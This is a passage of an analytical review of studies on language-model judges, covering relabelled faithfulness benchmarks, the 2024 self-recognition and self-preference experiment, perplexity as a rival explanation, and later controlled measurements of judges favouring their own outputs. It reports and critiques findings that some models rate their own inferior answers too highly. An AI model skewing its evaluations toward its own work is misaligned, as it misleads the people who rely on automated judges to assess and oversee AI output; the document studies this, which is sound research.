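When both models disagreed with the original label, the reviewers agreed with the models in 15 of 21 QAGS cases and 55 of 63 SummEval cases. With the new labels, GPT-5 mini's accuracy on QAGS rose from 86.0% to 90.2%, and Gemini's from 87.7% to 96.2%. The researchers estimate gains of 2.3 and 3.8 points on SummEval, but these estimates are less certain because nobody reviewed the other 142 cases.

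The reviewers' decisions depended heavily on whether a model had pointed to an error. The counts below follow from the percentages in the paper.

| Original label | Models' objection | Reviewers changed the label, QAGS | Reviewers changed the label, SummEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | At least one model quoted an error | 16 of 17 | 56 of 61 |
| Unfaithful | At least one model found no error | 6 of 24 | 22 of 39 |

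The original annotators may have overlooked real errors, which are easy to confirm once someone points them out. Or a confident reason and a highlighted phrase may have persuaded the reviewers to accept doubtful objections. Atasoy and colleagues write that such material "can meaningfully influence adjudicators' decisions". The reviewers had never done this kind of labelling and used their own definitions of an error, which may have made them easier to sway.

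*TRUE* offers a rough comparison. Its three best evaluators produced no written reasons, and 44% of the labels that all three disagreed with were wrong. The higher rates in the 2026 study, 71% and 87%, could be due to persuasion, but GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash are also much better models, so their objections were probably valid more often.

Other parts of the design also favoured the models. If the reviewers could not agree after discussion, the final label came from a majority of five votes: the original label, the two models and the two reviewers. When both models opposed the original label and the reviewers were split, the final label always matched the models' answer. The reviewers also saw only disputed cases, so errors that the models and the original annotators had all missed were not corrected. Changing a label that both models opposed could only raise the models' accuracy.

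A fairer test would show the reasons to only some reviewers and mix in undisputed summaries. It could also include false objections with plausible reasons, to measure how often reviewers accept them.

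## The 2024 experiment on self-recognition and self-preference

The judges on FACTS Grounding gave their own answers slightly higher scores than the other judges did, but leaderboard scores cannot show why. A judge may favour a certain style, whoever wrote the text. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) proposed instead that a judge can recognise its own text and favours it for that reason.

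The experiment tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B, a small open model, on summaries of news articles. Each model saw the article and either chose the summary it preferred or gave a score from 1 to 5. The prompts named no criterion, so the models were judging general quality, not faithfulness.

### How the experiment measured recognition and preference

The researchers took 1,000 articles from XSum and 1,000 from CNN/Daily Mail. Each model summarised every article, in one sentence for XSum and three or four short highlights for CNN/Daily Mail. The datasets also included a human-written summary of each article.

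In the pairwise measurement, a judge received an article, its own summary and a summary by another author, with no names attached. One prompt asked which summary it preferred, and another asked which it had written. The judge could answer only "1" or "2". If p is the probability it gave to the number of its own summary and q the probability it gave to the other number, the score is

p / (p + q).

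A score of 0.5 means no recognition or no preference, and 1 means that the judge always chose its own summary with full confidence.

The researchers asked every question twice, once with the summaries in each order, and averaged the two scores because the judges had a strong position bias. Swapping the order reversed the verdict in 25% of cases for GPT-4, 58% for GPT-3.5 and 89% for Llama 2. On CNN/Daily Mail, Llama 2 reversed nearly every verdict.

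Averaging a judge's scores over both orders can make position bias look like a weak self-preference. Suppose a judge gives its own summary a score of 0.95 when the summary comes first and 0.15 when it comes second. The average is 0.55, although position decided both verdicts.

In the individual measurement, the judge received one summary at a time and either scored it from 1 to 5 or answered whether it had written the summary. The researchers then divided the result for the judge's own summary by the sum of the results for both summaries, so scores of 4 for its own summary and 3 for the other give 4/7, or 0.57. Recognition was much harder here. Only GPT-4 had any real success, but it still answered "no" nearly every time, with an average probability of "yes" below 0.2 for every author, including itself. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 answered "yes" for most summaries, regardless of who had written them.

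### Results before any training

In the pairwise measurement, GPT-4 picked out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. For all three judges, human-written summaries were the easiest to tell from their own. Llama 2 could not tell its summaries from those of the other two models.

| Judge | Recognition, XSum | Preference, XSum | Recognition, CNN/Daily Mail | Preference, CNN/Daily Mail |
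|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Llama 2 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Panickssery and colleagues report self-preference in all three models, but these averages show it clearly only in GPT-4. GPT-3.5 slightly preferred other authors' summaries to its own on CNN/Daily Mail, and Llama 2 had almost no preference. The researchers also note that in earlier tests on other tasks, GPT-3.5 was better than GPT-4 at recognising its own text and more inclined to prefer it.

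### Whether GPT-4's summaries were simply better

A judge that prefers its own summaries is not biased if those summaries are better. The first version of the paper had no human judgments, so Panickssery and colleagues argued indirectly. If two judges compare their summaries and agree on every pair, their self-preference scores must add up to 1. The scores added up to more than 1, so they concluded that on some pairs each judge preferred its own summary.

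Position bias weakens this argument. A judge that chooses entirely by position scores 0.5 whatever the quality of the summaries. If GPT-4 scores 0.8 and the other judge scores 0.5 in this way, their scores add up to 1.3, even though the other judge has no self-preference and GPT-4 may be right every time.

The final version added a human check, in which twenty annotators compared 300 pairs of summaries by the three models, with three judgments for each pair. They preferred GPT-4's summary to GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and to Llama 2's 63% of the time, and GPT-3.5's to Llama 2's 58% of the time. The researchers concluded that GPT-4's preference for its own summaries was out of proportion to their quality.

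This is better evidence, but inconsistent annotators would also produce win rates near 50%. If GPT-4's summary were better in 80% of pairs and annotators picked the better one 70% of the time, GPT-4 would win only 62% of the comparisons (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3). A judge that chose GPT-4's summary 80% of the time could then be unbiased. GPT-4's scores in the table also appear to include comparisons with human-written summaries, which the annotators did not rate.

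The paper reports only averages for each pair of models and does not match the annotators' choices with the judges' verdicts on the same summaries. It therefore has no independent measure of which verdicts were wrong, so it cannot separate justified from unjustified self-preference. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, using GPT-5 to decide which summary was better. They found that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 showed no excess preference for their own inferior summaries.

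### Training the judges to recognise their own text

GPT-4 was the best of the three at recognising its own summaries and had the strongest preference for them, but it was also the strongest model in other ways. To change how well a single model recognised its own summaries, the researchers fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Each training example showed two summaries and the number of the one the model had written. The examples came from 500 articles in one dataset, and the researchers tested the models on the other 500 articles in that dataset and on the second dataset.

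The paper reports that both models reached over 90% accuracy at self-recognition. The detailed scores support this fairly well for GPT-3.5, whose self-preference rose at almost exactly the same rate as its self-recognition.

| GPT-3.5's training | Recognition, XSum | Preference, XSum | Recognition, CNN/Daily Mail | Preference, CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
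| 10 examples from XSum | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| 500 articles from XSum | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| 500 articles from CNN/Daily Mail | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

The effect carried over from one dataset to the other, so the model had not just learned the peculiarities of one set of articles.

Llama 2's results were weaker and less consistent. After training on 500 XSum articles, its recognition score was 0.79 on CNN/Daily Mail but only 0.45 on XSum. After training on CNN/Daily Mail, it scored 0.59 for recognition there, and its preference score was 0.5. The paper gives no significance tests for these results.

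Recognition and preference were also correlated at the level of individual summary pairs. Before training, GPT-3.5's confidence that it had written a summary had a rank correlation of about 0.4 with its confidence in preferring that summary. Llama 2's correlations were 0.73 on XSum and 0.50 on CNN/Daily Mail. Training the models to recognize their own summaries did not consistently strengthen these correlations.

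### The control tasks

Because any fine-tuning can change a model in unplanned ways, the researchers also trained control copies of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels, or the more readable one. Other control copies learned to always answer "1" or to answer at random. The table shows GPT-3.5's scores when training and testing used the same dataset.

| GPT-3.5's training | Recognition, XSum | Preference, XSum | Recognition, CNN/Daily Mail | Preference, CNN/Daily Mail |
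|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Length | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Vowel count | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Always "1" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Self-recognition and self-preference were correlated here too. Panickssery and colleagues take this as support for their explanation, because the correlation held whether or not the model had learned to recognise its own text.

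The same numbers suggest a simpler explanation, that training changed how GPT-3.5 answered any question of this form. The prompts for recognition, preference and the control tasks had the same layout and nearly the same wording until the final question, and they all required an answer of "1" or "2". A model trained to pick the longer summary may keep picking the longer one whatever the question is. That would explain the very low scores on CNN/Daily Mail if GPT-3.5's own highlights were usually the shorter ones. Likewise, a model trained to pick its own summary may keep picking it when asked which is better, without having developed any new preference.

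Two other results fit this explanation. The copies trained to answer "1" gave that answer to both the recognition and the preference questions. When the fine-tuned models wrote new summaries, some of the summaries consisted only of the characters "1" and "2", so the training had clearly affected more than recognition.

The individual scores are some evidence against it, because they come from a differently worded prompt with a different scale. Recognition training on XSum raised GPT-3.5's preference for its own summaries over human-written ones from 0.53 to 0.75 on this measure, but readability training alone raised it to 0.62. Recognition training raised its preference for its own summaries over GPT-4's only from 0.50 to 0.53.

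Panickssery and colleagues add that a feature such as length need not be a rival explanation. If a model recognises its summaries by their length, teaching it about length is one way to change how well it recognises them. This argument is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since almost any feature that affects both scores could count as a way the model recognises its summaries.

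In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Nina Panickssery (2024) found that Llama 3 8B could often tell its own text from that of other models, but lost all or most of this ability when they cut every text to the same length. It could still tell its text from human writing. (Arjun Panickssery, who led the summary experiment, is a different person.) The original experiment limited the length of the summaries but did not make them equal.

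### Reverse causation and swapped labels

A model might also identify its own summary by picking the better one, in which case preference would lead to recognition. To test this, Panickssery and colleagues checked whether fine-tuning had improved the models' writing. They left out the runs that produced broken summaries and had judges compare the remaining new summaries with the originals. The average preference for the new ones was 0.46, so the writing had not improved.

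This rules out only one form of reverse causation. A judge's preference for a summary may still lead it to label that summary as its own, even if the way it writes has not changed. A more direct test would train a model to prefer certain summaries and measure whether it then labeled them as its own.

In another experiment, the researchers labelled each summary with its author and then swapped the labels. The scores below show how strongly the judge preferred the summary it had actually written.

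| Dataset and labels | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum, correct labels | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| XSum, swapped labels | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.83 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, correct labels | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, swapped labels | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.97 |

On XSum, GPT-4 switched to the summary labeled as its own, and GPT-3.5 shifted slightly in the same direction. On CNN/Daily Mail, the labels made little difference, and GPT-4 still strongly preferred its own highlights even when they were labeled as another author's. Swapping the labels had no effect on Llama 2. Strangely, its preference for its own summaries was far stronger with labels of either kind than the 0.51 it had shown without them.

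GPT-4's result on XSum is the most direct evidence that information about authorship can change a judge's verdict, and *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that authorship labels affect other judges. But a judge that responds to a label may not identify the author of an unlabeled summary. The labels GPT-4 saw also named particular models, so it may have been responding to a model's reputation.

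Panickssery and colleagues are cautious about claiming that self-recognition causes self-preference. In the first version of the paper, they write that their experiments "can only provide evidence towards the causal hypothesis without fully validating it". They thought full validation would need tools for examining a model's internal workings that did not yet exist. They also limit their claim to general ability, so that a model better at recognising its own output will have a stronger self-preference. They do not claim to have shown that a judge prefers a particular summary because it recognises that summary.

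Ackerman and Panickssery made some progress on such tools later in 2024. They found a pattern of internal activity in Llama 3 8B that was linked to claiming authorship. Adding the pattern made the model say it had written almost any text, and subtracting it made the model deny writing its own. Researchers could test whether the same change also alters which summary the model prefers, which would avoid the side effects of fine-tuning.

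### Predictable text as a rival explanation

A judge could favour its own text without recognising it if it favours any text that it finds predictable. The usual measure of predictability is perplexity. A language model gives a probability to each possible next word, and for a text of N words,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log P(wᵢ | earlier words) ).

If a model gives the two words of a short text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the text's perplexity is 4, the same as if each word had been one of four equally likely options. A lower perplexity means the text is more predictable to the model. Models write by choosing words they give a high probability, so their own text usually has a low perplexity for them. The summaries in the 2024 experiment should have had an especially low perplexity, because the researchers set the models to choose the most probable word at each step.

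Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this explanation on chatbot conversations in which users had chosen the better of two answers. The judges again assessed general quality. The researchers first measured self-preference as

bias = P(judge picks its own answer | users preferred it) − P(judge picks the other answer | users preferred that one).

GPT-4 had the highest bias of eight models. It agreed with users in 1,852 of the 1,960 cases (94.5%) where they preferred its answer, but in only 118 of the 278 (42.5%) where they preferred the other answer, a difference of 0.52.

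Some of that difference may come from users' mistakes. Suppose GPT-4's answer is better in 95% of cases and users pick the wrong answer 10% of the time. Users will then prefer the other answer in 14% of cases, and about two thirds of those choices will be mistakes. A perfect judge would agree with only 32% of them but with over 99% of the choices in GPT-4's favour, so its measured bias would be 0.67 even though it had none.

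To test the effect of predictability, Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by the difference in their perplexity. Four of six models chose the more predictable answer more often than users did. For these four, the result was about the same whether or not the pair included the judge's own answer, so authorship seemed to have no effect beyond that of predictability.

The evidence is weaker than it looks because perplexity figures were not available for GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, so the test left out the model with the clearest self-preference. Of the four models that fit the pattern, only Vicuna 13B and Koala 13B had shown much self-preference. Newer Llama models also favoured predictable answers more than users did, but the data included none of their own answers, so their results could not show whether authorship mattered.

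*Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) had already found a similar pattern in GPT-4's scores for the SummEval summaries. Older systems wrote those summaries, so GPT-4 was not favouring its own text. The perplexities came from an earlier OpenAI model. The paper reports faithfulness separately from other qualities.

| Quality and score | Average perplexity, by GPT-4's scores | Average perplexity, by experts' scores |
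|---|---|---|
| Coherence, scored 2 | 8.15 | 6.80 |
| Coherence, scored 5 | 5.34 | 6.36 |
| Faithfulness, scored 2 | 7.61 | 7.42 |
| Faithfulness, scored 5 | 6.06 | 6.43 |

The gap between low-scoring and high-scoring summaries was about six times as large for GPT-4 as for the experts on coherence, but only about one and a half times as large on faithfulness. A preference for predictable text may therefore matter less when a judge checks faithfulness than when it judges how well a text reads. However, the faithfulness comparison is uneven, because the experts gave most summaries a 4 or 5 while GPT-4 gave many low scores.

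GPT-4 also tended to give higher scores when the source article itself was predictable, but the experts did not. GPT-4's ability to recognise its own writing cannot explain this tendency.

Recognition and predictability could both contribute to self-preference, and a model might even recognise its own text by how predictable it is. Llama 3 8B apparently did not, since Ackerman and Panickssery found that its claims of authorship correlated only weakly and inconsistently with perplexity. They also found that it would usually have been more accurate if it had relied on perplexity alone.

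Later tests give some support to the idea that self-recognition contributes to self-preference. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), self-preference persisted among the texts that judges found most predictable, and was stronger when they recognised the text as their own. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) reports that replacing words with synonyms reduced self-preference, but that having the judge paraphrase the competing answer increased it.

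## Self-preference measured again with stricter controls

The 2024 experiment on news summaries could not show whether a judge favoured its own text out of bias or because that text was better. Quality may also explain part of the 3.23% by which the FACTS Grounding judges favoured their own models. Later studies compare the judge's verdicts with a separate standard of quality. Most concern correctness or general quality, and only one scores faithfulness separately.

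### Comparing the judge with an outside standard

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used tasks whose answers a program can check: 500 maths problems, 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU knowledge test, and a set of short programming tasks. Eleven open models did the tasks, and each then compared its own answers with those of seven other models, with each pair shown in both orders. When exactly one answer in a pair was correct, the right verdict was known.

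When strong models preferred their own answers, those answers were usually correct. Qwen2.5 72B was right about 97% of the time when it preferred its own maths answer in such a pair. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was correct, it still chose its own 86% of the time in maths and 73% on MMLU. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, did so 30% of the time in maths and 48% on MMLU.

The 86% is not very reliable. It is the average of seven percentages, one for each opponent, and five of them are exactly 100%. A strong model rarely fails a problem that a weak one solves, so some of those percentages are probably based on one or two cases. Against GPT-4o, the strongest opponent, Qwen2.5 72B chose its own wrong answer 53% of the time in maths and only 21% of the time on MMLU.

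Most writing tasks have no answer key, and for these *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the combined verdict of three outside judges, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. It measures self-preference as the win rate a judge gives its own texts minus the win rate the outside judges give them. By this measure, Qwen2.5 72B underrated its own answers when comparing them with those of Llama 3.1 70B, giving them a win rate of 52.3% while the outside judges gave them 54.5%. Llama gave Qwen's answers 50.0%, so a comparison of the two models' verdicts alone would have suggested mild favouritism by Qwen.

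The outside judges are only a rough standard. On 100 pairs, they agreed with human annotators 74% of the time (a kappa of about 0.43). The judges and annotators gave the same model similar overall win rates (66% and 63%), so the judges are a better standard for averages than for single pairs.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human scores instead. Nine models from the Claude, GPT, Llama and Mistral families answered 596 prompts, then scored all 5,364 answers on six qualities, including faithfulness. Three trained annotators scored the same answers. If S is the average human score, the researchers estimated

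judge's score = constant + β · S + γ · own + λ · family.

Here "own" is 1 if the judge wrote the text and 0 otherwise, and "family" is 1 if another model from the judge's family wrote it. The constant varies with the judge and the quality being scored, so a lenient judge doesn't look biased. β shows how closely the judge follows the human scores, γ is its self-preference, and λ is its preference for related models. With a constant of 0, β = 0.8 and γ = 0.25, a text that people rate at 0.5 gets 0.40 from the judge if an unrelated model wrote it and 0.65 if the judge did.

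The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own texts, and the GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families. The effects were small, around 0.02, with most scores between 0.9 and 1. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored only about 0.02 apart, so the bias could change their ranking.

The annotators saw almost no difference in faithfulness between models, but Mistral Large favoured itself more on faithfulness than on the other qualities, and Llama 3 8B marked its own texts down on it. Most judges showed less self-preference on summaries than on open-ended questions. Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest that the judges may have seen the older summarisation datasets in training, but could not test this.

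Disagreement between annotators could create some of the apparent bias. Noise in the human scores makes the regression underestimate the effect of quality and attribute part of it to authorship. Suppose a judge has no self-preference, its scores rise one for one with true quality, and its own texts are better by 0.04. If noise halves the estimate of β, the regression will attribute only 0.02 of the gap to quality and the other 0.02 to self-preference. The annotators' agreement was low on average (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28), partly because nearly all the texts got high scores. Somewhat reassuringly, the estimates stayed similar when model judges replaced the humans as the standard. They also stayed similar when the researchers controlled for length.

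### Splitting the bias into two parts

Roytburg and colleagues show why the difference between a judge's win rate and the true one can mislead. Let A be the share of pairs in which the judge's own text is better. Let U be the judge's unearned self-preference, the average probability that it votes for its own text when the other text is better. Let M be its recognised merit, the same probability when its own text is better. Then

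bias = (1 − A) · U − A · (1 − M).

The first term is the credit that the judge gives its worse texts, and the second is the credit that it fails to give its better ones. With A = 0.7, U = 0.4 and M = 0.9,

bias = 0.3 × 0.4 − 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.12 − 0.07 = 0.05.

The judge picks its own text 75% of the time, although that text is better only 70% of the time. This 5-point overall bias is small, but it hides a serious fault, because the judge picks its own text 40% of the time when that text is worse (U = 0.4). If M, the rate at which it picks its own text when that text is better, were 0.83 instead of 0.9, the overall bias would be almost zero and U would still be 0.4.

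The total also depends on how good the judge's own answers are. A judge that guesses has U = M = 0.5, so its bias is 0.5 − A. If its answers deserve to win only 10% of the time, it will appear to overrate itself by 40 percentage points, even though it has no preference for its own work.

This probably explains a result in *Beyond the Surface*. Qwen2.5 0.5B overrated itself by 41.7 points against Llama 3.1 70B, while the 14B version did so by only 2.1 points, and the researchers concluded that larger models are less biased. But a judge that guesses would pick its own answers half the time, so if those answers deserved to win 8.3% of the time, it would also overrate itself by 41.7 points.

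### Voting on another model's inferior text

Looking only at U avoids the dependence on A but still doesn't isolate self-preference. A model usually gets a question wrong because the question is hard for it, so it will also have trouble judging anyone's answer to that question. It may choose its own wrong answer by mistake rather than out of favouritism.

Roytburg and colleagues therefore added a control. They take a question on which the judge's text lost to an opponent's, then find another model whose text also lost to that opponent's on the same question. The judge compares this substitute with the opponent's text. The excess self-preference is

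vote for its own inferior text − vote for the substitute,

where each vote is a probability averaged over both orders. If several models' texts qualify as substitutes, the researchers average the votes for them. The judge faces the same question and the same better text each time, but in the second comparison it cannot favour itself.

The next table applies this to the Qwen2.5 models from *Beyond the Surface*, using the same answers to AlpacaEval, a set of general requests. Llama 3.1 70B was always the opponent. The votes for substitutes can be calculated from the other two columns.

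| Judge | Vote for its own inferior answer | Vote for a substitute | Excess, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35.8% | 32.5% | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 24.9% | 15.7% | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 |

The smallest model did no better than chance. Larger models made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes were in their own favour. The earlier measure could not show that the larger models were both better judges and more biased on these requests.

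### How much of the self-preference remains

Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier experiments with 16 models and 37,448 pairs. They report that the control explains an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference.

That figure makes the remaining bias sound smaller than it is, because "measured self-preference" here includes every vote a judge gives its own inferior text, even ordinary mistakes, until the control removes them. If a judge votes for its own inferior texts 40% of the time and for substitutes 30% of the time, the control explains 75% of the measured self-preference, but the remaining ten percentage points could easily decide a ranking.

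The 89.6% also matches a plain average over the 50 combinations of judge and dataset outside the news-summary experiment. In 16 of them, the reduction was more than 100%, because the judge voted for substitutes more often than for itself. Counting those as 100% lowers the average to about 85%.

In 28 of the 54 combinations, the judge still favoured its own inferior text by a statistically significant margin. Some of the largest margins were on MMLU, mostly in larger models.

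| Judge on MMLU | Vote for its own inferior answer | Vote for a substitute | Excess, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.5% | 35.2% | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46.8% | 39.5% | 7.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 67.6% | 50.5% | 17.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |

Size alone doesn't predict a judge's excess. In maths, Llama 3.3 70B had an excess of −3.8 points, while Qwen2.5 72B had an excess of 20.0. The control also changed which judges looked worst. On programming tasks, Qwen2.5 72B voted for its own inferior code only 25.8% of the time, less than most other judges, but it had the highest excess, at 10.3 points.

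An excess may come from the answer in the judge's own text rather than from its authorship. Suppose a model has learned that the answer to a question is B, when it is C. It will favour any text that answers B, whoever wrote it. If the substitute gives a different wrong answer, such as D, the judge will prefer its own text because that text answers B.

Roytburg and colleagues tested for this by using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. In a second check, they used only the two models closest to the judge in overall accuracy. The results below are for three large judges, averaged over maths, MMLU and programming.

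| Judge | Excess, all substitutes | Excess, same wrong answer | Excess, two closest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.4 | 13.5 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 11.6 | 11.8 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 12.8 | 7.9 | 7.9 |

Only these three of the 11 judges had a positive excess under all three rules, so agreement with their own wrong answers doesn't fully explain their preference. The size of the remaining bias is uncertain because the figures vary so much, and the standard errors for the two Qwen models in the closest-model check are nearly four points.

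Some of the samples are very small. The 20.0 points for Qwen2.5 72B in maths come from 20 examples, and its 19.3 points on MMLU come from 50. The best judges have the fewest examples because they rarely produce the worse answer, so the test is least precise for the models that people are most likely to use as judges.

### The news summaries again

In Roytburg and colleagues' repeat of the 2024 experiment, the excess was clearly negative.

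| Judge and dataset | Inferior summaries | Vote for its own | Vote for a substitute | Excess, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, CNN/Daily Mail | 59 | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |
| GPT-4, XSum | 104 | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |
| GPT-3.5, CNN/Daily Mail | 114 | 46.8% | 69.0% | −22.2 |
| GPT-3.5, XSum | 173 | 50.0% | 69.8% | −19.8 |

Both judges probably gave their own summaries fewer votes because the substitutes were better, not because they were biased against their own summaries. The control requires only that both summaries lost to the same opponent, not that they lost by the same margin, and a judge should give more votes to a summary that lost narrowly. The substitutes for GPT-4's summaries came from Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek V3 and Hermes 3 405B, all newer than GPT-4.

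Errors in GPT-5's labels are another possible cause. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong at random, GPT-4's summary is truly better than the opponent's in 70% of pairs, and the substitute is truly better in 90%. Then 21% of the GPT-4 summaries labeled inferior are actually better, compared with 50% of the substitutes labeled inferior. A judge that was always right would vote for them at those rates, so its excess would be 21 − 50 = −29 points even though it had no bias for or against itself.

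Roytburg and colleagues checked the matching. Across judges and datasets, a judge's win rate correlated at 0.85 with the average win rate of its substitutes, and leaving out substitutes from the judge's own family made little difference. The matching therefore works reasonably well overall, but a mismatch is still possible in one experiment with a handful of substitutes. The repeated experiment is good evidence that the original did not establish self-preference in GPT-4, but only weak evidence that GPT-4 had none.

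### Pairs of equal quality

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to remove differences in quality from the comparison. Twenty models answered 100 requests from AlpacaEval. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers treated two answers as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. In one such pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking both recommended cleaning a showerhead by tying a bag of vinegar around it.

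Each model then judged its own answers against equally good ones by other models, in both orders. A vote for itself counted only if the model chose its own answer both times. For a baseline, the researchers gave the judge pairs of answers it had not written, treated one answer in each pair as the target, and counted how often the judge chose it in both orders. They subtracted this baseline from the rate at which the judge voted for itself.

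LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, had the highest self-preference, 0.307. It chose its own answers 74.1% of the time, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, −0.229, choosing its own answers 19.3% of the time against a baseline of 42.2%. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured other models' answers, and three showed no significant preference either way.

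Seven of the 20 models failed a basic test of judging, picking the better of two clearly unequal answers less than 80% of the time. Four of the seven did about as well as guessing, including the strong reasoning models DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The prompt required a single-letter answer, which may have put those two at a disadvantage. Of the 13 models that passed, six favoured themselves by more than 0.08, four favoured others by more than 0.08, and three fell in between.

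Subtracting the baseline corrects only for position bias. It cannot remove a judge's general style preference, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does. They define the baseline to include each pair twice, with each answer as the target once. If the judge is consistent about a pair, exactly one of the two targets wins, whichever style the judge prefers. The baseline is therefore always about half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent, and all 20 baselines are indeed below 0.5.

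A judge that favours long answers and also writes them will choose its own answers in most equal pairs. This method will measure a strong self-preference, even though the judge would choose any other model's long answers too. The study is therefore better evidence that judges differ in how much they favour their own style than that they favour texts because they wrote them. A judge that favours its own style will still rank its own model too high.

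The paired answers may not be equal in quality either. The scores GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the margin for calling two answers equal. In a check on difficult cases, three experts sorted answers into groups of equal quality, and their groups agreed with the automatic method on 79.8% of pairs.

The breakdown by type of task is unreliable. Qwen3 235B Thinking has an overall self-preference of 0.124, but one of the paper's tables lists values between 0.47 and 0.86 for the three task types that make up 86% of the requests. A second table lists different values for them, from 0.34 to 0.54, which are also too high to be consistent with the overall figure.

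Yang and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias in four models by having each model choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then taking the majority choice. Self-preference fell by an average of 31.5%. It fell by 69.9% for LongCat-Flash-Chat, so the average reduction for the other three models must have been much smaller.

### Judging one criterion at a time

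A judge may show less self-preference if it answers narrow questions instead of choosing the better text. José Pombal, Ricardo Rei and André Martins tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Their 12 judges, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, decided whether a text met one criterion at a time. The task is similar to a claim-by-claim check, although the criteria did not concern support from a source.

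On two of the three benchmarks, a program could determine the right verdict. IFEval has simple instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench has programming problems with 5,685 tests that the code should pass. The researchers counted how often a judge passed a criterion that the text had really failed, then calculated

ratio = wrong passes for its own texts / wrong passes for unrelated models' texts,

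with both counts taken as shares of the failed criteria. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 1.30 | 5.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 |

GPT-5's ratio of 20 is less alarming because GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts on code correct. For example, a judge that wrongly passes 10% of its own failures and 0.5% of other models' failures would have a ratio of 20. On IFEval, few ratios were clearly above 1, and GPT-5's could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 2.5.

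GPT-5's failures may also be subtler than those of weaker programmers, and so harder for anyone to detect. To control for this, the researchers grouped the programs by how often all 12 judges were right about them. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups, so difficulty explains part, but not most, of its bias.

The third benchmark, HealthBench, tests medical chatbots. Many of its criteria are subjective, so a majority vote of five models served as the standard for correct judgments. GPT-5 gave itself a relative bonus of about 4.6 points out of 100, and the small model Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9. GPT-5 was still biased when the comparison was limited to criteria that both it and another model had failed, a control close to the one Roytburg and colleagues used. It wrongly passed its own answers 1.46 times as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

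The bias on HealthBench was stronger for criteria about communication or emergency referrals than for criteria about accuracy. It was also stronger when a criterion described a fault, so a good answer should not meet it.

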